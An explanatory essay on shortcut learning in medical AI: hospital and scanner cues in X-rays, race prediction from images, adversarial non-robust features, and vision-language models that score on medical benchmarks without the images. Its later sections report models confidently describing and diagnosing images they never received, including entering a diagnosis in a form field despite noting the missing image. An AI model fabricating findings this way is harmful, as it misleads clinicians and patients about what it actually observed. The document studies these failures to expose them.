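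Suppose the signs in a film are five times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. At Mount Sinai's rate of pneumonia, a patient with those signs has a 72% probability of having the disease, and at the NIH's rate the probability is 6%. A hospital that enters its own rate can update it during an outbreak, but a network that has learned the rate from how the films look will keep applying the old one. The hospital also needs to check the rate before using it, since Mount Sinai's was high partly because films there were readily labelled as pneumonia.

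Images from a single hospital can also come from different sources. Zech and colleagues found that a network correctly classified each of 6,254 portable films as coming from Mount Sinai's emergency department or its wards. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency films with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they reviewed the images by hand. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%).

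The cue helped very little here. Most of the portable films came from the wards and the rates were similar, so ranking films by department alone would give an AUC of only about 0.51. The cue would help much more in a hospital that used one scanner for intensive care and another for outpatients. The doctor reading the result usually knows which ward the patient is on, and could count that information twice. The cue would also fail as soon as the hospital moved or replaced a scanner.

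The link between chest drains and collapsed lungs could hold in one hospital for decades, but a model that relied on it would still be of little use there for finding new cases, because doctors insert the drain only after diagnosing the collapse.

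## Predictive signals in images that people cannot see

A chest drain or a pen mark is easy to recognise once someone thinks to look for it. Networks can also use patterns that experts fail to see even when they know what the network is predicting. Several examples come from medical imaging. An experiment on everyday photographs went further by making every visible cue point to the wrong answer.

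### What a hip X-ray reveals about the hospital

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, trained models on 17,587 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. The models' task was to predict 20 things from the image alone: whether there was a fracture, five facts about the patient (such as age and whether they had recently fallen) and 14 facts about how the hospital had handled the case.

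All 20 predictions were better than chance on 5,970 held-out X-rays. The AUC was 1.00 for the model of scanner and 0.98 for its manufacturer. It was 0.79 for whether a doctor had ordered the X-ray as a priority, and 0.78 for whether there was a fracture. Another model, given no image but only facts like the scanner, the department and the order's priority, predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89. Adding the image did not improve the AUC.

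To find out how much of the image model's 0.78 came from such facts, the researchers built new test sets. Each set included the same 207 X-rays with fractures and about as many without, chosen to be more similar to the fracture cases in each successive set.

| How the X-rays without fractures were similar | AUC of the image model |
|---|---|
| Not at all (random choice) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
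| All five patient facts | 0.67 |
| Patient facts and hospital facts | 0.52 |

The model did no better than chance when everything was balanced. Balancing only age and sex, which a researcher might try first, revealed almost nothing.

A fracture detector from Australia suggests that a model can still detect fractures well after matching. Its AUC was 0.99 on both a random selection of its own hospital's X-rays and a matched one, although fewer variables were available for matching than in Badgeley and colleagues' study. This detector first found the hip joint and then examined it at high resolution. Badgeley and colleagues had shrunk each whole X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels and summarised it in ten numbers that captured the largest differences between X-rays. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of those numbers. A thin fracture line changes an image very little, so the summary probably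 lost most of it. Their study is good evidence of what happens when the fracture is hard to detect and the scanner is easy to identify, but weaker evidence of what a better fracture detector would do.

People can know what a cue indicates without being able to identify its pattern in the image. The model used information about which scanner took the image, but nobody can point to the pattern of pixels that identifies the scanner. Knowing that the cue indicated the scanner was enough for Badgeley and colleagues to balance the test set using the hospital's records.

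### Beer, beans and knees

In *The Risk of Shortcutting in Deep Learning Algorithms for Medical Imaging Research* (2024), Hill, Koback and Schilling chose targets that could not plausibly be predicted from a knee. They trained ResNet18, a small standard network, to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided refried beans and whether they avoided beer. Medical Independent (2025) reported AUCs of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. The images came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American research project, and numbered more than 25,000 according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*.

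Hill and colleagues attribute these results to shortcuts and reject the idea that beans or beer leave a trace in the knee. Possible cues include differences in X-ray equipment, and Hill told Healthcare in Europe that the algorithm could even learn the year an X-ray was taken.

A short calculation suggests that the beer network combined several cues. If a yes-or-no cue occurs in a share *a* of the people who avoid beer and a share *b* of those who don't, ranking people by that cue alone gives

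$$\text{AUC}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,(a-b)$$

An AUC of 0.73 requires a gap of 46 percentage points between *a* and *b*. Patients' drinking habits are unlikely to differ that much between machines or clinics.

If men drink more beer than women, a network that recognised men by their larger knees could predict beer drinking better than chance, even at other hospitals. A COVID-19 detector that relied on sex could also beat chance at other hospitals. The network's success would not show that beer affects knees. Murphy's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* quotes a similar warning from Hill and colleagues that discovery through such a network requires far more proof than a correlation.

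### Race in images that no longer look like X-rays

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. Radiologists generally assume that race is almost impossible to tell from such images.

The three main collections of chest X-rays came from 53,073, 65,400 and 90,518 patients. Networks trained on them identified Black patients in held-out images with AUCs between 0.94 and 0.99. When the researchers tested networks on the collections they had not been trained on, the AUCs were still between 0.96 and 0.98, so the cue still worked on images from other hospitals, where many hospital marks stop being predictive. Networks could also identify race from mammograms (AUC 0.81) and X-rays of the neck (AUC 0.92).

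The researchers then tested whether differences in build or illness could explain the networks' performance. Models given this information directly did poorly. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, the diagnoses gave at most 0.61, and age, sex, disease and build together reached only 0.65. Among patients whose X-rays showed no disease, the networks still scored about 0.94.

Damaging the images did not isolate the cue either.

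| Chest X-rays used | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| At least 160 by 160 pixels | Above 0.95 |
| Brightest areas, mostly bone, removed | 0.94 to 0.96 |
| Noise added | 0.74 to 0.80 |
| Blurred | 0.64 to 0.72 |
| Areas marked by a heat map covered up | At least 0.67 |
| Reduced to 4 by 4 pixels | Better than chance |

In another test, the researchers removed the gradual changes in brightness and kept only fine detail. Networks trained on these images still did well when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the images were X-rays. The researchers also divided each image into a three-by-three grid, and most of the squares were nearly as informative as the whole image.

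Perhaps many weak cues added up, as in the earlier worked example. Suppose each cue follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, the cues are independent, and each has the same AUC. Then *n* of them together have

$$\text{AUC}_n=\Phi\big(\sqrt n\;\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC}_1)\big)$$

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Forty-five cues with an AUC of 0.61 each would reach 0.97 together, and the loss of any ten would lower this only to 0.95. Nobody knows whether the networks worked like this, but if they did, a search for *the* feature that reveals race would fail because there isn't one. Race is a social category, as Gichoya and colleagues stress, so there is little reason to expect it to correspond to a single pattern in the body.

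They could only rule out explanations for which they had records. One of their results also leaves some doubt, because a network trained on data in which diseases were equally common across races had an AUC of only 0.75. Balancing data usually means discarding some, so the smaller training set may explain the low AUC, but the network may also have lost a useful cue.

*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports different results for ultrasound videos of the heart. Networks predicted age and sex accurately, including at another institution. Their predictions of race were less accurate, did not transfer well, and seemed to depend on recognising other characteristics that differ between racial groups. The two studies used different kinds of image, so both could be right.

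Gichoya and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they write that AI models appear to use their ability to recognise race to produce different health outcomes. Their models were trained to recognise race, just as Zech and colleagues trained a network to recognise hospitals, so the results show only that the images contain this information. The concern is still reasonable, because *RoentMod*, a 2026 paper on chest X-rays, lists signs of age, sex and body size among the established causes of shortcuts. For example, an enlarged heart is more common in older people, so a model can get better scores at detecting the condition by recognising age.

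### Features that a small change can reverse

With medical images, it is hard to rule out that the networks used something a specialist could learn to see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) ran more tightly controlled experiments on everyday photographs in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*.

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, usually too little for a person to notice, to make a network give the wrong answer. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that many of these alterations work by changing a cue that really predicts the answer. Many researchers had instead regarded the errors as faults in the networks, caused by overfitting or by the geometry of high-dimensional data.

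They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is *ρ*-useful if it is correlated with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho,\qquad \rho>0$$

It is *γ*-robustly useful if it stays correlated with the label after an opponent has made the most damaging change *δ* from a permitted set Δ(*x*):

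$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma,\qquad \gamma>0$$

A useful, non-robust feature satisfies the first condition but not the second.

An invented example shows how a feature can predict an image's class even though people cannot see it. Each photograph in CIFAR-10, a standard collection, consists of 3,072 brightness values between 0 and 1. Suppose that a faint pattern runs through all the photographs, and that its strength in each class follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.25, centred on +0.4 in one class and −0.4 in the other. The sign of the strength then gives the right class about 95% of the time.

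Suppose an opponent changes the image by a distance of 0.5, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes. Changing it along the pattern shifts the strength by 0.5 towards the wrong class, so an average of +0.4 becomes −0.1 and the sign is right only about 34% of the time. In the units of the definitions, the correlation falls from 0.85 to −0.21. If the change is spread evenly over the image, each value moves by about two of the 255 steps on the usual brightness scale.

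Ordinary training rewards a feature for being useful and ignores whether it is robust. Adversarial training, by contrast, computes the loss on the most damaging permitted version of each image:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here *f*<sub>θ</sub> is the whole network with weights *θ*. A network trained this way has a reason to avoid the faint pattern.

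### Learning from photographs with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features alone are enough to classify normal photographs:

1. They trained a standard network, ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, including dogs, frogs and ships.
2. They assigned every training photograph a new class. In one version they chose it at random, and in another they always took the next class on the list, so that every dog became a frog.
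3. They altered each photograph in 100 small steps so that the network would assign it to the new class, keeping the total change within a distance of 0.5.
4. They saved the altered photograph with the new class as its label. To a person, it was still a normal picture of a dog, and the label "frog" was simply wrong.
5. They trained a new network from scratch on these photographs alone.
6. They tested the new network on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

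They repeated this on a selection from ImageNet, a larger collection, with its categories merged into nine groups.

| Training photographs | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on the ImageNet selection |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, next class as the label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet figures are harder to compare with chance because more than half of the original categories in that selection are breeds of dog.

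The bottom row is the most informative, because the new network got 43.7% of the test photographs right. If it had learned only from the visible animals, it would have connected the shape of a dog with the answer "frog" and been wrong on almost every photograph, so it must have learned a good deal from the alterations. These contained patterns that the first network associated with frogs, and the same patterns evidently occur in unaltered photographs of frogs.

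A companion experiment removed the non-robust features instead. For each original photograph, the researchers took an unrelated one and adjusted its pixels until the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network responded to it as it did to the original. They then trained a new network on the adjusted photographs in the ordinary way. It classified 85.4% of normal test photographs correctly, and 48.2% when an opponent could alter each one by a distance of up to 0.25. A network trained on the original photographs classified 95.3% and 4.5% correctly. Ordinary training can therefore produce a much more robust network if the data contain different features. The new network's lower accuracy on normal photographs suggests that the removed features had been useful.

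### Objections to the experiment

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published comments on the paper. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) pointed to a weakness in the version with random labels. Altering a dog towards "frog" might also make it very slightly frog-like in visible ways. Random labels have no other connection with what the photographs show, so a network could learn from even that faint resemblance.

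To measure this, Goh trained a linear classifier using only ten robust features, meaning features that small changes cannot reverse. When trained on the random labels, it reached 23.5% accuracy on normal test photographs, which is a lower bound on how much visible features can explain. When trained on the next-class labels, it reached 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. He concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy in the next-class version. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had designed that version partly because of the concern that visible features could explain the accuracy.

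Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that exploit quirks of one particular network. These examples don't fool other networks, and a new network trained on them learns nothing that helps with normal photographs. Engstrom and colleagues accept that such examples exist and say they never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They claim that removing the quirks would not eliminate adversarial examples. They also see Nakkiran's result as support for their own finding that types of network that learned more from the relabelled photographs were also more easily fooled by adversarial examples made for the first network.

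Wallace suggested that the new network was merely copying the first one. He showed that a network can learn from unaltered images that another network has labelled wrongly. Engstrom and colleagues agree that the new network copies features, but point out that copying could only help on real photographs if those features were useful there. They give the example of a network that labels pictures with green backgrounds as frogs. A second network trained on its mistakes will learn to associate green with frogs, and will often be right.

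Later work has questioned how general the useful features are. Li and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found that these features were much less useful to networks that learn without labels, such as by filling in missing parts of images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to superposition within the network, meaning that the network represents more features than it has units, so the features share units and interfere with each other. A small change to an image could exploit that interference even if a person would recognise every feature involved. This account also has to explain why a second network can learn to recognise real frogs from the alterations, since interference peculiar to one network should not help another.

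The original experiment has a limit that matters more for spurious correlations. Ilyas and colleagues tested their networks on photographs from the same collections as the training data. A pattern that came from how the collectors found, shrank or compressed the pictures would have passed this test as easily as one that came from the animals, and both fit the paper's definition of "useful".

### Artefacts and unknown markers

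The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that people need a way to sort such features. Some may be genuine properties of the things in the images, which scientists could investigate. Others may be artefacts of the way instruments or networks process the data. Both kinds can be useful for prediction, so usefulness doesn't distinguish them.

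In telescope photographs, bright stars often appear with spikes, which come from struts inside the telescope. In pictures from one telescope, the length of the spikes is still a good guide to a star's brightness. Somebody who knows where the spikes come from can use them safely and will expect them to change with another telescope. If people can't recognise a feature, they can't tell whether it belongs to the object or was produced by the instrument.

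Buckner also reports experiments in which people were shown adversarial images and a choice of labels, and did much better than chance at guessing which label a computer would choose. So some of these patterns may be partly visible to people who are asked the right question. He thinks people may miss the rest because their eyesight is limited or because they cannot take in fine patterns spread across a whole image.

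In Scientific American, Andrea Vedaldi, a computer scientist at Oxford, describes how a feature that people can't recognise could be valuable. Suppose a network learns from old mammograms, labelled by whether each woman later developed breast cancer. It might then flag the tissue of a woman who seems healthy, because it has detected a marker of risk that doctors don't know about.

The same warning could come from an artefact. If women with a family history of cancer tended to go to one clinic, the network might have learned to recognise that clinic's machine. A radiologist could see neither the marker nor signs of the machine in the mammogram, and so would have no grounds for preferring one explanation over the other.

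Researchers could gather evidence to help decide between these explanations without seeing the cue. They could compare women from the same clinic, scanned on the same machine in the same year, as Badgeley and colleagues did with hip X-rays. They could also apply the network to old mammograms from other countries. If it still identified the women who later became ill, an unknown property of the tissue would be more likely. But researchers can only match women on recorded facts, and a cue like age could still predict illness in another country without telling doctors anything new.

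### What an explanation could consist of

In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas separate two complaints that people often make together. A model is inscrutable if its rules are too numerous or intertwined for a person to follow. It is non-intuitive if a person can follow the rules but can't see why they should hold.

Badgeley and colleagues' model without images could be non-intuitive without being inscrutable. It was a logistic regression, so anybody can read off how much each fact adds to the estimated risk of a fracture. But if it gave a large weight to a particular scanner, a puzzled doctor would need a fact about the hospital, for instance that the emergency department uses that scanner, rather than a more detailed description of the calculation.

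The first task with an inscrutable network is to find out what it responds to. If its output depends on something that already has a name, such as the scanner, a short explanation may be enough, even if nobody can see the pattern. A doctor who is told that the prediction depends on the scanner learns that the output partly repeats information they already have. Badgeley and colleagues simulated a doctor who combines an image model's output with facts about the patient as though the two were independent. The AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a single model that took the overlap into account.

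Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as a model relies on non-robust features, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. A method that makes its explanations look sensible will hide some of what the model uses. They therefore think that people must build their preferences into training itself.

This seems right for explanations that try to *show* a person the cue, but it is too strong for explanations in general, because the sentence about the scanner is both meaningful and faithful. Research can sometimes name an unnamed cue by finding out what produces the pattern. Until then, an honest explanation of Vedaldi's network might be limited to how often its warnings have been right, for which women and on which machines.

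For some decisions that could be enough. Vedaldi's example is a woman considering a preventive mastectomy, a hard choice even when the reason is a known genetic variant. The operation removes the tissue whatever the marker turns out to be, so she most needs to know whether the estimate of her risk is reliable. Identifying the marker would help determine whether a less drastic treatment could lower the risk.

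## Medical question-answering models that score well without the image

The hospital marks and invisible patterns described so far were all in the image. A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and answers in text, so it can also pick up cues from the question. Several such models keep most of their score on medical benchmarks when researchers remove the images.

This is strong evidence that a model can pass those benchmarks without the images. Different tests would be needed to show that a model ignores an image when it has one, or that it would fail in a clinic.

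### Cues in the question

A test item usually consists of a scan or photograph, a question and a list of possible answers, and the score is the share of questions the model answers correctly. A model can find the right answer from the text alone in several ways. A description of a patient with a fever and a productive cough suggests pneumonia even without the X-ray. If the right answer is usually "yes", a model can do well by always answering "yes". The wrong options may be implausible, or the question may have been in the model's training data, since public benchmarks tend to end up in web text.

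The problem predates medical benchmarks. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) traces attempts to measure it in visual question answering back to 2016.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, work out how much a model loses in training by ignoring the image. Write *Q* for the question, *V* for the image and *A* for the answer. Under the log loss, the best model that ignores the image does worse than the best model that uses it by

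$$H(A\mid Q)-H(A\mid Q,V)=I(A;V\mid Q)$$

Here *H* is the entropy, the lowest average log loss any predictor can reach with the information after the bar. The difference, *I*, is the information the image adds once the model has the question.

Suppose the image always settles the answer. If half the answers are "yes" and half "no", ignoring the image adds at least 0.69 to the average cross-entropy loss per question. If nine in ten are "no", it can add as little as 0.33, and a model that always answers "no" is right 90% of the time. Using the image still lowers the loss, but by less as the text becomes more informative. Across ten kinds of question, from chest X-rays to scanned documents, Ahmed and colleagues found that supplying the image raised accuracy by between 1 and 77 percentage points.

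### Scores after removing the images

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini-3-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks, three of them medical. Each model answered the questions once with the images or video frames and once without. The prompts stayed the same, so they still referred to an image when there was none. Their mirage score is the accuracy without images divided by the accuracy with them. Each model's average score was between 70% and 80%. The benchmark averages ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones towards the top.

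The mirage score counts lucky guesses, so it makes the text look more informative than it is. VQA-RAD, one of the medical benchmarks, consists of 430 yes-or-no questions about radiology images. A model that answers 70% of them correctly with the images and guesses at random without them would have a mirage score of 71%.

The paper gives enough detail to correct for random guessing on MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 five-option questions about microscope images. Guessing would score 20% on average, so the last column below gives the ratio of the two accuracies after subtracting 20% from each.

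| Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Score kept, after subtracting chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% | 57% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |

Without images, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro kept more than half of their above-chance accuracy, so the text helped them a great deal. Gemini-3-Pro kept much less. Its figures also conflict with a central claim of the paper, that for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them. Here, accuracy was 32.1% without images, and adding them raised it by 36.7 points. The counts without images come from a separate part of the paper, so they may belong to a different run.

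#### A text-only model in first place

Asadi and colleagues also trained a language model that cannot take images, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct (about three billion weights), on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions it ranked first, ahead of all the large multimodal models in the comparison, and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

The original Qwen model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test questions. It must have learned patterns in how the benchmark's questions and options were written, much as the rule that ranked X-rays by hospital relied on how the films were collected. Training on 100,000 questions from the same source also gave it an advantage over the radiologists. The result is strong evidence of a flaw in ReXVQA, but it doesn't show how the larger models reached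 their answers.

#### Questions that need the image

A stricter test uses only questions that nobody should be able to answer from the text alone. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) selected 175 such questions from a benchmark based on the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Clinicians had agreed that each required the image, and many asked only for the diagnosis. Random guessing would score 20%.

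| Model | Without the image | With the image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.7% | 66.3% |
| OpenAI o3 | 37.7% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 67.4% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 33.7% | 58.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.4% | 46.3% |

GPT-4o scored low because it often declined to answer without the image. A doctor would want this, but the benchmark counts refusals as wrong answers.

Gu and colleagues then replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. When they replaced all four, GPT-5's accuracy with the image rose to 90.9%, because the wrong answers had become easy to rule out. Without the image, its accuracy fell to 20.0%, which is chance, because it could no longer use the original wrong options to find the right one.

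The answer options could have helped the model in at least two ways. People who write exam questions choose wrong answers that resemble the right one, so the option that has most in common with the others is a good guess. The model could also have recalled the question from its training data after seeing a familiar set of options. Gu and colleagues' results fit both explanations.

### Telling the model that the image is missing

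Benchmark designers often look for questions that can be answered without the image by telling a model that there is no image and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues found that this method misses some of those questions. When they told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, the model did worse in 23 subjects, better in five and equally well in two. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026), which uses medical exam questions, therefore leaves out images without telling the models.

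Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model works in a different mode when it assumes an image is present, and can then use hidden patterns that it doesn't use when guessing. This is possible, but they compared the two conditions in only one model, GPT-5.1. Their instruction also asked the model to write down its reason for the answer, which could also have changed its accuracy.

In B-Clean, the researchers' own method for cleaning a benchmark, every model being compared answers all the questions without images and isn't told that the images are missing. The researchers then discard each question that at least one model gets right. With GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models, this removed 77% of MicroVQA, 74% of MedXpertQA-MM (a set of expert-level medical questions) and 75% of MMMU-Pro.

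The cleaning also removes sound questions that a model happened to guess correctly, so those percentages don't measure how many questions were flawed. Three models guessing independently at random among five options would remove 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of a sound benchmark. The cleaning also keeps only the questions that every model got wrong from the text alone. If a model still relies on the text when it has the image, that reliance will lower its accuracy most on these questions. This may be why GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, which is below chance.

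Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that scores on a cleaned benchmark are useful only for comparing the models used in the cleaning. Even for those models the evidence is limited. Their order changed on two of the three benchmarks, but on MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro were only 1.1 points apart after cleaning, on 428 questions.

### Changing the image instead of removing it

Testing a model without an image may not show how it behaves with one. For example, in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) replaced X-rays with random noise or a photograph of a cat. Three vision-language models then said "no" whenever they answered a question about whether a finding was present, so their accuracy depended only on how often "no" was correct.

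The study used 2,548 yes-or-no questions and eight systems: five vision-language models, two language models that received only the question, and an image classifier that received no text. In the main test, which covered questions about whether a finding was present, the researchers kept the question but substituted X-rays from other patients. One substitute had the same correct answer as the original, and another had the opposite answer. A model that recognises the finding should change its answer only for the opposite X-ray, while a model that ignores the image would keep its answer both times.

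| System | Accuracy on all questions | Correct answers changed, opposite X-ray | Correct answers changed, same-answer X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 53.6% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 48.4% | 25.7% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 53.5% | 23.9% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 15.0% | 13.6% |
| MedGemma-27B-text (no image) | 55.3% | 0% | 0% |
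| DeepSeek-R1-7B (no image) | 40.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Image classifier (no text) | 72.2% | 59.5% | 17.7% |

The classifier's accuracy covers only the 1,852 questions about whether a finding was present.

LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered "yes" to every question regardless of the image. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed its answers about equally often for both substitutes, so its answers didn't depend on the finding.

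MedGemma-27B-text scored 55.3% without seeing an X-ray, which was better than both of these, but the score reflects little information about the patients. Always answering "no" would have scored 52.0%. MedGemma-27B-text answered "yes" to 92.6% of the questions about whether a finding was present, so it scored 91.8% on 452 questions where the finding was always present and 46.4% on 1,400 questions where "yes" and "no" were correct almost equally often.

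Lotfinia and colleagues therefore also compared the systems on 1,976 questions that need the image, averaging each system's accuracy on "yes" cases and its accuracy on "no" cases. Always giving the same answer scores 50% on this measure. MedGemma-27B-text scored 53.0% without seeing the X-ray and Gemma-4-26B scored 63.4% with it, so seeing the X-ray helped, but not by much.

#### What it means to keep half the answers

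Gemma, Qwen, MedGemma-1.5 and the image classifier all kept roughly half of their correct answers when the substitute X-ray should have reversed them. A system that is poor at interpreting X-rays will also misread some of the substitutes and give the same answer, so these results do not show that the systems ignored the image half the time. Even the classifier, which received no question, kept 40.5% of its answers.

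The four systems did respond to something that differs between X-rays with and without the finding. It may not have been the finding itself, since the substitute X-rays could also differ in other ways, such as which medical devices they show or how they were taken. All four systems changed at least two thirds of their correct answers about pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), but three of them changed fewer than 6% of those about atelectasis.

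The researchers also covered the region that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding on each of 100 X-rays. This changed between 20.5% and 27.7% of the correct answers from the three vision-language models that used the image. Those figures fall between the results for two radiologists who took the same test and changed 38.4% and 13.3% of their correct answers. Enough evidence often remains outside the marked region to support the answer.

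Gu and colleagues ran a similar swap on 40 questions, replacing each image with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, which they interpret as a sign that it relied on superficial associations between images and answers. The results also show that it used the images, because its two accuracies add up to 135%. A model that ignored the images would give the same answer to both versions of a question and be right on at most one, so its accuracies could total at most 100%.

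### Descriptions of images that do not exist

A model can answer correctly without the image by choosing a likely option. Asadi and colleagues found that models also describe images they never received, without showing any doubt, and called this a mirage. They wrote 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" and sent them without images. Models including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 described the missing images more than 60% of the time on average. Adding a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most models.

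When asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Gemini-3-Pro invented diagnoses of disease more often than it described a healthy patient, and melanoma and heart attacks were among its most common diagnoses. Asadi and colleagues had falsely told Gemini-3-Pro that there was one attachment, so their experiment doesn't show how often it would invent a diagnosis after an ordinary failed upload. They also found that models detected missing images more often in the companies' own chat interfaces than through APIs, unless the message mentioned an attachment.

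Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, argue that mirages include two different failures. In the first, the model answers from the wording without using visual information. In the second, it forms a false image internally and answers as though it had seen it. If they are right, removing verbal cues from the data would address only the first failure.

Ben-Levi and colleagues looked for these failures in two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL-Instruct, when the models had the images. They labelled an answer as mirage-like if the model gave nearly the same response with and without the image. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognise such answers from the model's internal activity. The probes generally worked best on VQA-RAD, where 2,909 of the 2,969 mirage-like examples came from questions that seemed to need the image. On MedXpertQA, only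 about half did. The researchers suspect that false images dominate on VQA-RAD, while both failures occur on MedXpertQA, which makes mirage-like answers there harder for the probes to recognise.

This evidence is indirect. A model that examines a normal X-ray and describes it as normal may give the same response it would have given without the image, so the label can include answers that depended on the image. Ben-Levi and colleagues present the division as a hypothesis and have not tested it by intervening on the models' internal activity.

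Experiments on wording also suggest that mirages don't all have the same cause. In *Hearsay* (2026), Claude was given no image and diagnosed melanoma in 94% of cases when the prompt mentioned a "skin mole", but declined every time when it mentioned a "skin lesion". GPT-5.4's diagnoses stayed in the same category when the wording changed. In one setting, Claude acknowledged in its text that the image was missing for 66% of its invented diagnoses, but still entered a disease in the form's diagnosis field. Software that read only that field would pass on the diagnosis without the warning.

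### From the benchmark to the clinic

Answering from the text can be legitimate. Clinicians rated a benchmark of questions from the medical journal *JAMA* as mostly solvable from the text, and GPT-5's accuracy on it fell only from 86.6% to 82.9% when Gu and colleagues removed the images. Doctors also form an opinion from a patient's history before they look at a scan, and a model that does this well could be useful.

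Other cues in the text are missing in a clinic because they come from the person who wrote the benchmark question, who knew the answer and chose the wording and the wrong options accordingly. Like a chest drain in an X-ray, these cues exist only because somebody has already made the diagnosis, so a doctor who wants to know what an X-ray shows can't supply them.

Lotfinia and colleagues' comparison of models with radiologists shows that scores depend heavily on the choice of cases. On 80 X-rays that all showed the finding being asked about, three radiologists scored between 58.8% and 81.3%. MedGemma-27B-text, which received no X-rays, scored 83.8%, and LLaVA-Med-7B scored 100% by always answering "yes". On 200 cases, half of which showed the finding, two of the radiologists scored 86.0% and 82.0%, while the eight systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. This second result is better evidence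 against relying on these systems than any test with missing images, although answering isolated yes-or-no questions is very different from clinical work.

Missing images matter more directly in a clinic, where uploads fail and files get mixed up. Ahmed and colleagues trained 10 models, some more than once, to decline to answer when the image was blank or unrelated to the question. Before this training, the models answered as if they had the right image in 45% to 88% of such cases. Afterwards, they did so in 3% to 18%. Most of the remaining failures involved a wrong image of the right kind, such as another patient's X-ray. The training also made models decline some questions with valid images. Across four training runs, one model declined 3.5% to 25% of such questions.

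Models released since mid-2026 still make related mistakes when they have all the images. *Trick-or-Treat* (Banerjee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) paired 40 real chest X-rays with artificial photographs of patients. Each X-ray had one photograph showing a sign of the same disease, such as chickenpox blisters, and another showing something similar but unrelated, such as ordinary acne. The table gives the share of unrelated photographs in which a model reported a significant abnormality that wasn't there.

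| Model | Photograph alone | Photograph with X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 37.5% | 57.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25.0% | 45.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 35.0% | 45.0% |

The increase for Gemini 4 Argon could easily be due to chance. When the photograph did show the disease, adding the X-ray reduced all three models' errors.

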